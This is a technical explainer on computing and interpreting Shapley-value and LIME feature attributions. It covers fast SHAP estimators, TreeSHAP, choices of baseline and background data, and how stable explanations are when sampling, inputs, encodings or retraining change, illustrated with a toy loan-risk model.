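Since 2024, researchers have greatly reduced the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy. Musco and Witter changed how KernelSHAP chooses its sample. With 15 features, KernelSHAP's own weights would make it pick sets of one feature four times as often as sets of seven. Their method, Leverage SHAP, samples each set in proportion to its influence on the regression, which works out to picking every size equally often. They proved that it needs a number of evaluations roughly proportional to M log M, instead of 2^M, to fit the weighted sum almost as well as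 using every set would. The accuracy of the contributions still depends on how close the model is to a weighted sum.

With 10 evaluations per feature, Leverage SHAP had about half the squared error of the optimized KernelSHAP in the standard SHAP software. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) also shows a theoretical advantage for Leverage SHAP. The number of evaluations sufficient for the error to follow its large-sample pattern grows with M log² M for Leverage SHAP and with M log⁴ M for KernelSHAP.

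Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, replaced the weighted sum with a more flexible model. Their Tree MSR method evaluates a sample of sets and trains a collection of decision trees to predict a set's worth from its members. Shapley values are additive, so the values for the game equal those for the trees plus those for the trees' errors. Tree MSR calculates the trees' values exactly and estimates the errors' values from evaluations held back from training. If the trees predict well, the errors are small and so is the uncertainty in this estimate.

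The researchers compared five methods on eight data sets, with 40 evaluations per feature. One method, Linear MSR, works like Tree MSR but fits a weighted sum instead of trees. The researchers measured the squared error in the contributions as a share of the sum of the squared true values. The square root of that share, expressed as a percentage, roughly indicates the typical error.

| Method | Mean relative squared error | Square root |
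|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Linear MSR | 0.00054 | 2.3% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Tree MSR | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

All five methods are easily accurate enough to distinguish a contribution of 0.1875 from one of 0.10. The better methods matter most when contributions are close together or the model is slow to evaluate. With very few evaluations, Tree MSR can't train its trees well and does worse than KernelSHAP. The model being explained for the larger data sets was a random forest, which may have favoured Tree MSR because it also uses trees. *Verified SHAP* (2026), which computes exact values for neural networks too large for earlier exact methods, confirmed that Leverage SHAP beats KernelSHAP but found Tree MSR's performance on these networks volatile.

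Two methods from 2026 extend the regression instead. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's weighted sum and gets more accurate values, but the number of possible terms grows quickly. Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP uses decision trees to find the important interactions and fits only terms that don't cancel when sets of features are compared with their complements. They tested 11 estimators on eight prediction tasks, with about 100 evaluations per feature, and OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.5. On a crime data set with 101 features, its squared error was less than a quarter of Tree MSR's and about a sixth of Leverage SHAP's. Tree MSR was slightly better on two neural networks, one for text and one for images.

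A competing method that ignores interactions among five or more features did best on some tree models. It did poorly on both networks, where Fumagalli and colleagues found that such interactions were still present. The best estimator therefore depends on the kind of model.

All of these methods fix how they sample before any results are available. ShapleyOG (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the results so far to choose what to evaluate next. It estimates the worth of every set of features, along with the uncertainty of each estimate, and then evaluates whichever set and complement should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. Across 14 tasks, it had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and it sometimes needed only about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP for the same accuracy.

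Choosing the sets can take up to 15 minutes for 8,192 evaluations of a model with many features. Rundel and colleagues found that this was worthwhile when each evaluation took a tenth of a second or more. When each took a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reached the same accuracy sooner. Witter co-wrote the papers on Leverage SHAP, Tree MSR, OddSHAP and ShapleyOG, so comparisons by other groups would be valuable.

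### TreeSHAP: using the structure of the model

SHAP values for decision trees can be calculated without sampling, which matters in lending because gradient-boosted trees are widely used there. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes *TreeSHAP*, an algorithm that calculates the values without listing every set of features. Unlike KernelSHAP, it needs access to the model's internal structure.

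The loan model can be drawn as a tree that splits on A, then B, then C, and ends in eight leaves, one for each of the eight risks. To find the worth of {A}, TreeSHAP follows the applicant's branch at the split on A. At the other two splits, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it, which is half here. The result is ¼·(0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.8) = 0.45, as before.

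Each leaf contributes its value to this total, multiplied by one factor for each feature on the path to it. The factor is 1 if we know the feature and it leads towards the leaf, 0 if we know it and it leads away, and the share of training cases that go towards the leaf if we don't know it. Features off the path don't affect that leaf's contribution. TreeSHAP can therefore go down each path once, tracking what proportion of all the sets reaches each leaf. It then sums the results over leaves and trees, which it can do because Shapley values are additive.

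TreeSHAP's running time for T trees with up to L leaves each and a maximum depth of D grows with T·L·D² instead of exponentially with the number of features. At a depth of six, D² is 36, whereas 20 features form more than a million sets.

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) gives a faster way to compute Shapley values. It supposes that we know each of the other features with probability p. In the loan model, the missed payment then adds 0.125 if we don't know about the high debt and 0.25 if we do, or 0.125 + 0.125p on average. Averaging this over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, 0.1875. The same holds for any model, and for trees, eight well-chosen values of p are enough to compute the average as precisely as the computer's arithmetic allows. On 12 benchmark models, the method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor.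 The developers of XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting, have adopted it.

TreeSHAP has two versions, which can give different lists of contributions. The path-dependent version, described above, takes its averages from the training counts stored in the tree. Wettenstein and colleagues say it is the most used, although it can give different explanations for two trees that make identical predictions. The other version averages over an explicit set of background data. It takes longer but gives exact values for that background. These values have no sampling error, but the analyst may still have chosen the wrong way to fill in absent features.

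### From single predictions to a global ranking

With a method this fast, an analyst can explain every case in a data set and combine the results. The usual summary is the average size of each feature's contributions, ignoring their signs because positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel. Over the eight loan cases, for example, each feature's contributions add up to exactly zero.

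| A, B | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Contribution of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | ±0.10 |
| 1, 0 | 0.0625 | −0.1875 | ±0.10 |
| 0, 1 | −0.1875 | 0.0625 | ±0.10 |
| 0, 0 | −0.0625 | −0.0625 | ±0.10 |
| **Average size** | **0.125** | **0.125** | **0.10** |

The contribution of C is positive for a short job and negative for a longer one. In the global ranking, the values for the missed payment and high debt are only a quarter larger than the value for the short job, although for the refused applicant they are almost nine-tenths larger. The ranking also depends on which cases are averaged. Among refused applicants alone, the averages would be 0.1875 for the missed payment, 0.1875 for high debt and 0.10 for the short job.

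Plotting all the contributions instead of averaging them preserves more information. A missed payment contributes 0.1875 for applicants with high debt and 0.0625 for the others. This difference is a sign that missed payments and debt interact, which a single applicant's list of contributions doesn't show. Chen and colleagues use such plots to show interactions and non-linear effects in a model that predicts income from census data.

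The short job comes last in the global ranking, but it has the largest contribution for every applicant with no missed payment and no high debt. A bank that used its global ranking to explain decisions to these applicants would name the wrong feature first.

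## What stands in for an absent feature

Most models cannot run with an input missing. To find the worth of a set of features, SHAP must therefore give the model a value for every feature outside the set, and LIME must replace whatever it removes. The analyst can use a fixed reference value, draw values at random from data, or draw only values that fit what we already know about the applicant. The choice can change a contribution's size, rank and even its sign.

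### A fixed baseline

A *baseline* is a single reference input that supplies the value of every absent feature. For the loan model, an obvious choice is an applicant with A = B = C = 0, whose risk is 0.1. The missed payment and the high debt then contribute 0.25 each and the short job 0.20, which add up to the 0.70 gap between the baseline's risk and this applicant's 0.80. The short job accounts for 29% of the gap with this baseline, compared with 21% when SHAP averaged over all eight cases.

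Zero is often an arbitrary value, however. Suppose the bank had instead used 1 to mean at least a year in the job. The all-zero baseline would then represent a short job, like the applicant's, so the short job would contribute nothing. Chen and colleagues give a similar example in which being male contributes 0 if men are coded as 0, and −10 if they are coded as 1. A baseline of average values solves this problem for a weighted sum, but it may describe nobody, since the average of a gender column is part male and part female. In images, any pixel that matches the baseline gets no credit.

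The freedom to choose a baseline can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest that a refused applicant may want a baseline that matches them on everything they can't change. They can't undo a missed payment, so this baseline would include one, along with low debt and a longer time in the job. The high debt then contributes 0.50, the short time in the job 0.20 and the missed payment 0. These figures help an applicant decide what to do next, but a reader who didn't know the baseline would wrongly conclude that the missed payment had made no difference.

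### Drawing values from background data

*Marginal* replacement uses many baselines instead of one. It takes the absent values from rows of *background data*, regardless of the applicant's known values, and averages the model's outputs. Each feature's contribution is then the average of its contributions with each row as the baseline. In the loan model, the missed payment contributes 0.25 against a row with neither a missed payment nor high debt, 0.50 against a row with high debt only, and 0 against the half of the rows that already have a missed payment. The average over all the rows is 0.1875, as before.

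The analyst still has to choose the rows. If the background data contain only the six kinds of applicant who got a loan, the base value falls to 0.20 and the contributions change again:

| What stands in for absent features | Starting risk | Missed payment | High debt | Short job | Short job's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = B = C = 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 29% |
| Missed payment, low debt, longer job | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 29% |
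| All eight cases | 0.325 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.10 | 21% |
| The six cases with a loan | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 17% |

Every row of the table is a correct set of Shapley values for the same applicant and model. The rows explain the applicant's higher risk relative to different baselines, such as the average applicant or the average successful one.

*VARSHAP* (2025) treats this dependence on the background as a flaw. In its experiment, SHAP's contributions for one point varied significantly when data far from that point changed, while LIME's stayed stable. But SHAP compares a prediction with the average, so its contributions have to change when the average does. The experiment is a good reason not to read SHAP values as a description of the model's behaviour near the applicant.

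Some analysts draw each absent feature's value separately instead of taking them all from the same row. This also breaks any links among the absent features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that it can change even the base value. Suppose a model multiplies two yes/no features that always match and equal 1 in half the rows. Its average output is 0.5 with whole rows but 0.25 with separate draws.

### When one feature reveals another

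*Conditional* replacement draws only values that fit the known features. If we know that an applicant is 22, for example, it will not fill in 30 years of work experience. Marginal and conditional replacement give different contributions when features depend on one another, but they give the same contributions in the loan data, where the three features are independent.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the simplest example. A model takes only x₁ as input and returns its value. The data also contain x₂, an exact copy of x₁, and both are 1 half the time. We want to explain the model's output of 1 when both features are 1.

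| Known features | Average output, marginal | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only where we know only x₂. Marginal replacement fills in x₁ at random, so the average output stays at 0.5. Conditional replacement fills in 1, because x₁ must also be 1, so the average output rises to 1. With marginal values, x₁ contributes 0.5 and x₂ contributes 0. With conditional values, each feature adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each contributes 0.25, although the model never reads x₂.

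This is consistent with the Shapley value's basic property that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, because the property concerns the game and not the model. In the conditional game, x₂ adds information about x₁. Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same effect in a linear model trained on real data to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features. The model ignored seven of them. Conditional replacement gave those seven nonzero contributions, while a fixed baseline gave them zero.

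They go too far in concluding that having so many versions of the Shapley value makes its uniqueness meaningless. The uniqueness theorem still determines a single answer once the analyst has chosen a version.

### Inputs that cannot occur

Marginal replacement combines some of the applicant's values with values from other people. When features depend on one another, the result may be a person who could not exist. The 22-year-old, for example, may well be given 30 years of work experience. Researchers call such inputs *off-manifold* because they lie outside the region where real data fall. *RelShap* (2026) describes the default version of KernelSHAP as the most widely deployed example of this kind of replacement. LIME has the same problem when it perturbs tabular data.

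The model had no such cases to learn from, so its outputs for them are extrapolations. Suppose that missed payments and high debt always occurred together. No data could then distinguish the bank's formula from 0.1 + 0.5·A + 0.2·C, which ignores debt. The two formulas would give different risks only for applicants with a missed payment and low debt, and there would be no such applicants.

| Contributions of the missed payment and the high debt | Bank's formula | Formula that ignores debt |
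|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.125 and 0.125 | 0.25 and 0 |
| Conditional | 0.125 and 0.125 | 0.125 and 0.125 |

Marginal values show that the formulas are different, but computing them requires running the model on impossible applicants. Conditional values stay within the real data but don't show this difference. Someone checking the bank's code would want the marginal values, though an applicant might reasonably object to an explanation that depends on how the model would treat people who don't exist.

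### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but these are hard to compute, so they used marginal averages as an approximation. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether the approximation is a defect or an improvement.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, criticise KernelSHAP for assuming that features are independent. They argue that the worth of a set of features should be the best estimate of the model's output given those features, and that a good estimate uses everything the features reveal. Because features in real data are very rarely independent, KernelSHAP may give a completely wrong answer. In simulations with three features and a linear model, KernelSHAP worked well when the features were independent, but all their conditional methods did better once the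 correlation exceeded 0.05.

Janzing and colleagues regard the marginal average as the right definition. They distinguish a real-world feature from the number entered into the model. If we learn that a borrower has high debt, we may think a missed payment more likely, but typing "high debt" into the model's debt field does not change the missed-payment field. To find out how an input affects the output, they argue, we should therefore set that input and leave the distribution of the others alone, as marginal replacement does. This is an *intervention* in Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which is why many papers call marginal values "interventional" and conditional ones "observational".

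Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations, in which marginal values had the smaller errors. Neither set of simulations can settle the dispute, because each team measured errors against the values it wanted to estimate. Aas and colleagues took the conditional values as the truth, while Janzing and colleagues took each feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly the marginal value for a linear model.

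In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on Lending Club loans and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of value. They replaced up to ten features with their averages, one at a time in order of rank, and measured how far the predicted odds of default fell. The odds fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was nearly inevitable with a linear model, because the marginal value measures the effect of that change. Even so, it is the relevant test for an applicant who wants to know what counted against them in the bank's model.

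For their other test, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values found more of the 40, because those values spread credit to genes that the model had dropped. The goal here was to use the model to learn about biology.

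Researchers trained a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes and then used marginal values. This took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation, and worked about as well. A scientist who wants an explanation to reflect the data may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation method.

The choice matters most in checks for discrimination. Suppose x₂ in the copying example is a protected characteristic and x₁ is some fact that reveals it. The marginal value of x₂ is 0, so an auditor might conclude that the characteristic plays no part. Its conditional value of 0.25 shows that the output still varies with the characteristic, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues suggest using conditional values to detect this. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite mistake, concluding that the model uses a feature when it doesn't. An auditor who computes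 both values can avoid both errors. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that developers can build discriminatory models whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless, so a harmless-looking explanation doesn't prove that a model is fair.

### Estimating conditional values

Averaging the outputs of people in the data who share the applicant's known values soon fails as a way to compute a conditional average, because exact matches are rare. Chen and colleagues point out that hardly anyone is exactly 5.879 feet tall. If each of the applicant's values is unique in the data, knowing any single feature leaves only the applicant. Whichever feature is added first gets the whole gap, so all the features get equal contributions, even those the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi note that a tiny amount of random noise in the data is enough to cause this.

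Aas and colleagues tried several remedies, including giving more weight to people whose known values are close to the applicant's and assuming that the features follow a joint bell curve. They found that the weighting worked very well when only a few features were known, and that the bell curve did so when more were known. Other researchers train a separate model to fill in the gaps or to predict the average output directly. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models pretrained on tables. Nobody knows the true conditional averages outside simulations, so it is hard to tell how wrong any of these estimates are. Path-dependent TreeSHAP partly accounts for dependence, but Aas and colleagues found that it can be highly inaccurate when features are dependent.

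Researchers don't agree on which version is standard. The paper on tabular foundation models calls the conditional form standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP default to the marginal one. For explaining a bank's decision, marginal values are the better default because they are easier to estimate and give no credit to features the model doesn't use. If two features are strongly linked, conditional values are worth computing as well.

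### Bringing in causes

Conditional values take into account that features go together, but not why. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Causal Shapley Values* that an explanation should reflect what causes what in the real world. Their example is a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature alone, applied to two days at 13°C, one in winter and one in autumn. Marginal values explain both days the same way, although 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn.

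Suppose each extra degree adds 100 rentals. The average temperature is 12°C over the year, 5°C in winter and 15°C in autumn. The prediction for each of the two days is then 100 rentals above the average.

| Version | Winter day: season | Winter day: temperature | Autumn day: season | Autumn day: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | +100 | 0 | +100 |
| Conditional, and causal | −350 | +450 | +150 | −50 |
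| Asymmetric | −700 | +800 | +300 | −200 |

*Causal Shapley values* fills in the absent features with values they would likely take if we set the known ones in the real world. Changing the season would change the temperature, so the season gets some credit, and in this case the causal values equal the conditional ones. The two differ if the model reads only the season, as a model of hotel bookings might. The temperature then gets credit under conditional values, because a warm day suggests summer, but none under causal values, because warming the air would not change the season.

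*Asymmetric Shapley values*, from a 2019 paper of that name, count only the joining orders in which causes come before their effects. The season always joins first and gets full credit for its effect on the temperature. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), an analyst who knows of only one root cause can still use the method by putting that cause first and averaging over all orders of the other features.

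This gives up *symmetry*, the rule that two features which add the same amount to every set get the same contribution. SHAP's uniqueness theorem also depends on this rule. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that Lundberg and Lee's three properties do not guarantee uniqueness without it, because contributions computed by adding features in one fixed order also satisfy them.

Heskes and colleagues show that without symmetry, even a causal link of zero strength can change the contributions. In the loan data, high debt and missed payments are unrelated. If an analyst declares that debt causes missed payments, debt must join first. Debt's contribution then falls from 0.1875 to 0.125 and that of the missed payment rises to 0.25, although the model and the data are unchanged.

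Both methods require knowledge of which features cause which, and Chen and colleagues note that this is unknown in the vast majority of applications. A bank, for instance, would have to decide whether debt leads to missed payments or the reverse. Causal values make most sense when the causal direction is certain, as with season and temperature.

### What to disclose

Readers can't be expected to notice a poor choice. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with explanations based on eight versions of the Shapley value. The version affected how clear they found the explanation and how confident they felt, but none reliably made their decisions more accurate.

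The analyst should therefore state what stood in for absent features. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends always reporting the baseline with the contributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a fuller checklist, using a credit risk model as an example. The sample entry states that the output is the probability of default, the background is 1,000 rows of training data, the replacement is marginal and the calculation is exact. It also warns that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

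If the values are conditional, the report should also explain how the analyst estimated the dependence between features. "We used SHAP with the default settings" is not enough, because defaults differ between programs and change between releases. For the refused applicant, two sentences would be enough: "These figures explain why your risk score is 0.80 when the average is 0.325. The average covers all eight types of applicant equally, including those we refused."

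## Why the same prediction can get a different list

Two analysts who follow the same checklist can still show the refused applicant different lists. The software may draw different random samples, the applicant's details may differ slightly, someone may recode a feature, the bank may retrain its model, or an analyst may switch to another explanation method. Only a change caused by random sampling is certain to be noise. In the other four cases, the model, its input or the question has changed, and a good explanation may have to change too.

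### Comparing two lists

Suppose one run gives the missed payment a contribution of 0.19, the high debt 0.18 and the short job 0.10, and a second run swaps the first two values. The simplest way to compare the lists is by the distance between them, the square root of the summed squared differences in the contributions. Here it is only 0.014, yet the applicant sees a different main reason. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that this distance can make SHAP look stable even when the leading feature changes.

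*Rank correlation* ignores the sizes and compares the order. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σdᵢ² / [M(M² − 1)],

where M is the number of features and dᵢ is how many places feature i moves between the lists. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. In the example two features move one place each, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. In a long list, agreement among the unimportant features can keep ρ high even when the top of the list changes.

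*Top-k overlap* is the share of the first k features that the two lists have in common. In the example it is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 3. Some researchers instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list's top k. If two lists share two of their top three features, their overlap is 0.67 and their Jaccard index is 0.5.

For small changes of input, the usual measure is the *local Lipschitz ratio*, the largest value of

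‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over inputs x′ close to x. Here φ(x) is the list of contributions for x, and the double bars stand for distance. A low ratio means that similar inputs get similar lists.

### Random sampling

For the refused applicant, the exact SHAP values of the missed payment and the high debt are equal, at 0.1875. Suppose the software draws 100 background rows at random instead of averaging over all eight cases. The sample will rarely contain exactly as many people with only a missed payment as people with only high debt, so the two contributions will typically differ by about 0.035. Each comes first in about 47% of runs, and they tie in the rest. The short job is far enough behind to come last almost every time. With 1,000 rows the typical difference shrinks to 0.011, but the missed payment and the high debt are still equally likely to come first.

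Hwang and colleagues looked for this effect in four real data sets and five types of model. They kept the model and the person fixed and drew five sets of 100 background rows, the number common in SHAP's own tutorials. In one case, a neural network confidently rejected a loan applicant. One run listed the main reasons as the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration, while another listed savings, the checking account and credit history. Changes among the top features were widespread and also occurred for confident predictions.

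Both lists may be correct for their own background rows, but nobody had a reason to pick one sample over the other, so for the applicant the difference is noise. Hwang and colleagues also tried better samples. A method that compresses the training data into representative rows reduced the differences in the size of the contributions but not the changes in their rank. Summarizing the data by clusters made the runs agree more, but the lists could be far from those produced with the full training data. Repeated runs are also slow, as a single run over 9,000 people took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

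LIME's noise comes from its perturbations. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on each of several inputs and recorded the top three features from each run. On artificial data, different runs picked different features. On one message from an electronics or cryptography newsgroup, every run picked "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". On a random forest that imitated COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, LIME consistently chose the same five features over 50 runs, including age and race.

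The number of features seems to greatly affect how much the list changes between runs. Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, 2026) ran LIME and KernelSHAP with ten random seeds on 22 event-log data sets, such as hospital records. They measured how similar the selected features were from run to run with the Variable Stability Index. For a neural network, LIME scored between 0.28 and 0.96. KernelSHAP scored at least 0.78 on seven data sets with no more than 26 types of event, but at most 0.34 on three with more than 300. It ran out of memory on the other 12. Each score comes from only ten cases, but the gap in KernelSHAP's scores is wide enough to suggest that a sample size that works for a short loan form may be far too small for a long record.

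### Small changes to the input

The values in a record are rarely exact, so it matters whether small differences in them change the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued in 2018 that similar inputs should get similar explanations, and they found that popular methods often did not provide them. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the results, LIME's explanations could be stable when the model was linear but were not always stable when it was nonlinear.

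Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose a score called CIES for this kind of stability. They make 20 copies of a case, add random noise of about 3% to the numerical features and explain every copy. The score is

CIES = 1 − (average weighted change in the contributions) / (weighted size of the original contributions),

or 0 if that is negative. A feature's weight is proportional to one divided by its rank, so changes at the top of the list cost the most. A low local Lipschitz ratio guarantees a high CIES.

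The tests used tree-based models of customer churn, credit risk and staff turnover, with exact SHAP values, so sampling noise did not affect the scores. Random forests scored between 0.77 and 0.97 on average, and LightGBM, a program for gradient boosting, between 0.70 and 0.94. Some individual cases were very fragile despite these averages. In LightGBM's worst setting, the scores for individual employees ranged from 0 to 0.89.

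Explanations can be stable even when the model is poor. On the staff data, a random forest's explanations scored 0.94 for stability, although the model was poor at identifying people who would leave. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding leavers without false alarms, was 0.17. When the researchers added artificial examples of leavers to the training data, F1 rose to 0.33 and stability fell to 0.77. The original explanations may have been so stable because the model predicted that hardly anyone would leave, so there was little to explain.

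Some changes in an explanation are also correct. If a bank's model refuses everyone who earns less than £30,000, applicants on £29,999 and £30,001 should get different explanations. A stability score penalises that difference, so it is more useful as a warning that a case lies near a threshold than as a grade for the explanation method.

### Recoding a feature

A bank can store age in years or in bands, usually for reasons unrelated to explanations. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested how much this choice affects explanations. Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees on UCI Adult, US census data from 1994, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without retraining it, Patel then replaced each person's age in the input with the midpoint of an age band, using three, five or ten bands with either equal widths or equal numbers of people.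 Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time and compared age's contribution with its contribution when the input was exact age.

Patel also reran each method on the exact ages with new random seeds, to find out how much the contribution changes when only the seed does. The table shows the typical change from recoding divided by the typical change from rerunning.

| Age bands | KernelSHAP | LIME |
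|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 |

SHAP's change was larger than its noise in all six conditions, and LIME's in two. The ratio of 59 corresponds to a change of only about 0.02 in a predicted probability, and is large because SHAP's noise was tiny. Recoding could still have affected LIME where the ratio was below 1. Patel used the same random perturbations for exact and banded ages, which reveals changes that someone comparing two ordinary runs would not see.

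LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeats, but it also used far fewer model predictions. KernelSHAP evaluated 1,500 sets of features with 40 background rows each, or up to 60,000 predictions per person, against 5,000 for LIME. Sampling noise usually falls with the square root of the sample size, so twelve times as many perturbations would make LIME about 3.5 times as consistent, which would remove most or all of the difference.

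SHAP was also far steadier here than in the experiments by Hwang and colleagues, probably because Patel's reruns drew new sets of features but kept the same 40 background rows. If so, the noise floor excludes the variation from choosing those rows.

SHAP's greater sensitivity may not be a weakness, because recoding changed the ages the forest received. With three bands of equal width, everyone under about 41 was entered as 29. Patel proved that KernelSHAP then gives exactly the values it would give for the original forest if the person and the background rows all had banded ages. SHAP's list must also reflect any change in the gap between the prediction and the average, whereas LIME's surrogate can absorb it in its constant term.

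Recoding age barely changed the rankings. The median rank correlation between the lists before and after recoding was at least 0.979 in every condition, and the median top-three overlap was always 1. Two LIME runs that both used exact ages agreed less well, with a median correlation of 0.944. A reader who wants only the three main features would notice no difference, but one who compares the size of age's contribution with occupation's might reach a different conclusion.

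The usual checks would not reveal the change either. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, and LIME's median R² hardly changed. But depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% of people kept the same class while their SHAP value for age shifted more than it did in 95% of the reruns. The experiment covers one feature, one data set and one model, so the exact ratios will not carry over to other cases. The method can still be used elsewhere, because anyone who claims that a choice alters an explanation can first measure how much the explanation changes when that choice stays the same.

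Someone who wants to mislead can also exploit recoding. Patel reports that Hwang, Bell and colleagues showed in 2025 that choices such as age bands can shift SHAP values, and warned that this could make a discriminatory model look neutral.

### Retraining the model

When two features carry nearly the same information, training can produce equally accurate models that differ in which one they rely on. Suppose again that missed payments and high debt always occurred together. The formulas 0.1 + 0.5·A + 0.2·C and 0.1 + 0.5·B + 0.2·C would then fit the data equally well. Both give the applicant a risk of 0.80, but the main reason changes. With marginal replacement, SHAP gives the missed payment 0.25 and the high debt 0 under the first formula, and the reverse under the second.

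Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this problem into a theorem. They define three properties that people might want from a ranking of features:

- It is *faithful* if one feature ranks above another whenever the model gives it a larger contribution.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is *complete* if it puts one of any two features above the other, with no ties.

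No ranking can be complete, stable and faithful if two possible models disagree about which of two features contributes more. A complete ranking has to put either the missed payment or the high debt first, say the missed payment. A stable ranking must then put the missed payment first for both models. But one of the models gives the high debt the larger contribution, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. The researchers checked this proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

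The proof assumes only that two such models exist, which the paper calls the Rashomon property. It compares contributions however they were calculated, so it applies to LIME as well as SHAP, and to single predictions as well as global rankings. Whether the assumption holds depends on the data. Correlation alone doesn't guarantee it, although the paper's subtitle says that no ranking succeeds "under collinearity". In data from Lending Club, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but retraining never reversed their order because age was clearly more important.

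The paper's more specific results need further assumptions. Its claim that ranking two correlated features is a coin toss holds when the features are equally important and the training procedure treats them alike. For gradient boosting, Caraker and colleagues also derive that the favoured feature gets 1/(1 − r²) times the contribution of the other, where r is the correlation between them. This assumes that each feature's contribution is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it, and it uses a simplified formula for those numbers. At a correlation of 0.9 the predicted ratio is 5.3, but in their experiments the ratio of splits was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The predicted ratio is therefore a rough guide at best, but the main theorem does not depend on it.

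To see how common the problem is, they trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public data sets, changing only the random seed. They called a data set unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 data sets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. One such pair is enough to make a data set unstable, even if both features are near the bottom of the list, and data sets with more features have more pairs. The survey shows that a full ranking is often unreliable, but it doesn't show that the top reason usually changes.

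The survey also used global rankings. The researchers argue that lists for single predictions are, on average, at least as unstable as global rankings, because averaging over people removes noise. This assumes that averaging doesn't change the gap between two features. But the gap varies from person to person, and one feature may clearly dominate for a particular applicant even when the order of the two is uncertain in the global ranking.

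Their simulation of 10,000 loan applications is more direct evidence. Each application had five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features. Among 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models was used to explain the refusal. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which an applicant might not care much about, since the problem is low income either way.

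Lists differ even more between types of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same person, across 20 data sets. In 76.8% of these pairs, the top-three lists differed by at least one feature, and in 8.0% they shared no features. The first figure includes cases where the third and fourth features swapped places. In the census data, sex could be among the top three for a logistic regression but not for a gradient-boosted model, so an audit could flag one and pass the other. That may be the right outcome, since two models can make the same prediction when only one relies on sex.

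Whether retraining or sampling changes the list more depends partly on the size of the data set. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed SHAP's lists more than new background samples did on small data sets, and less on large ones.

### Averaging over many models

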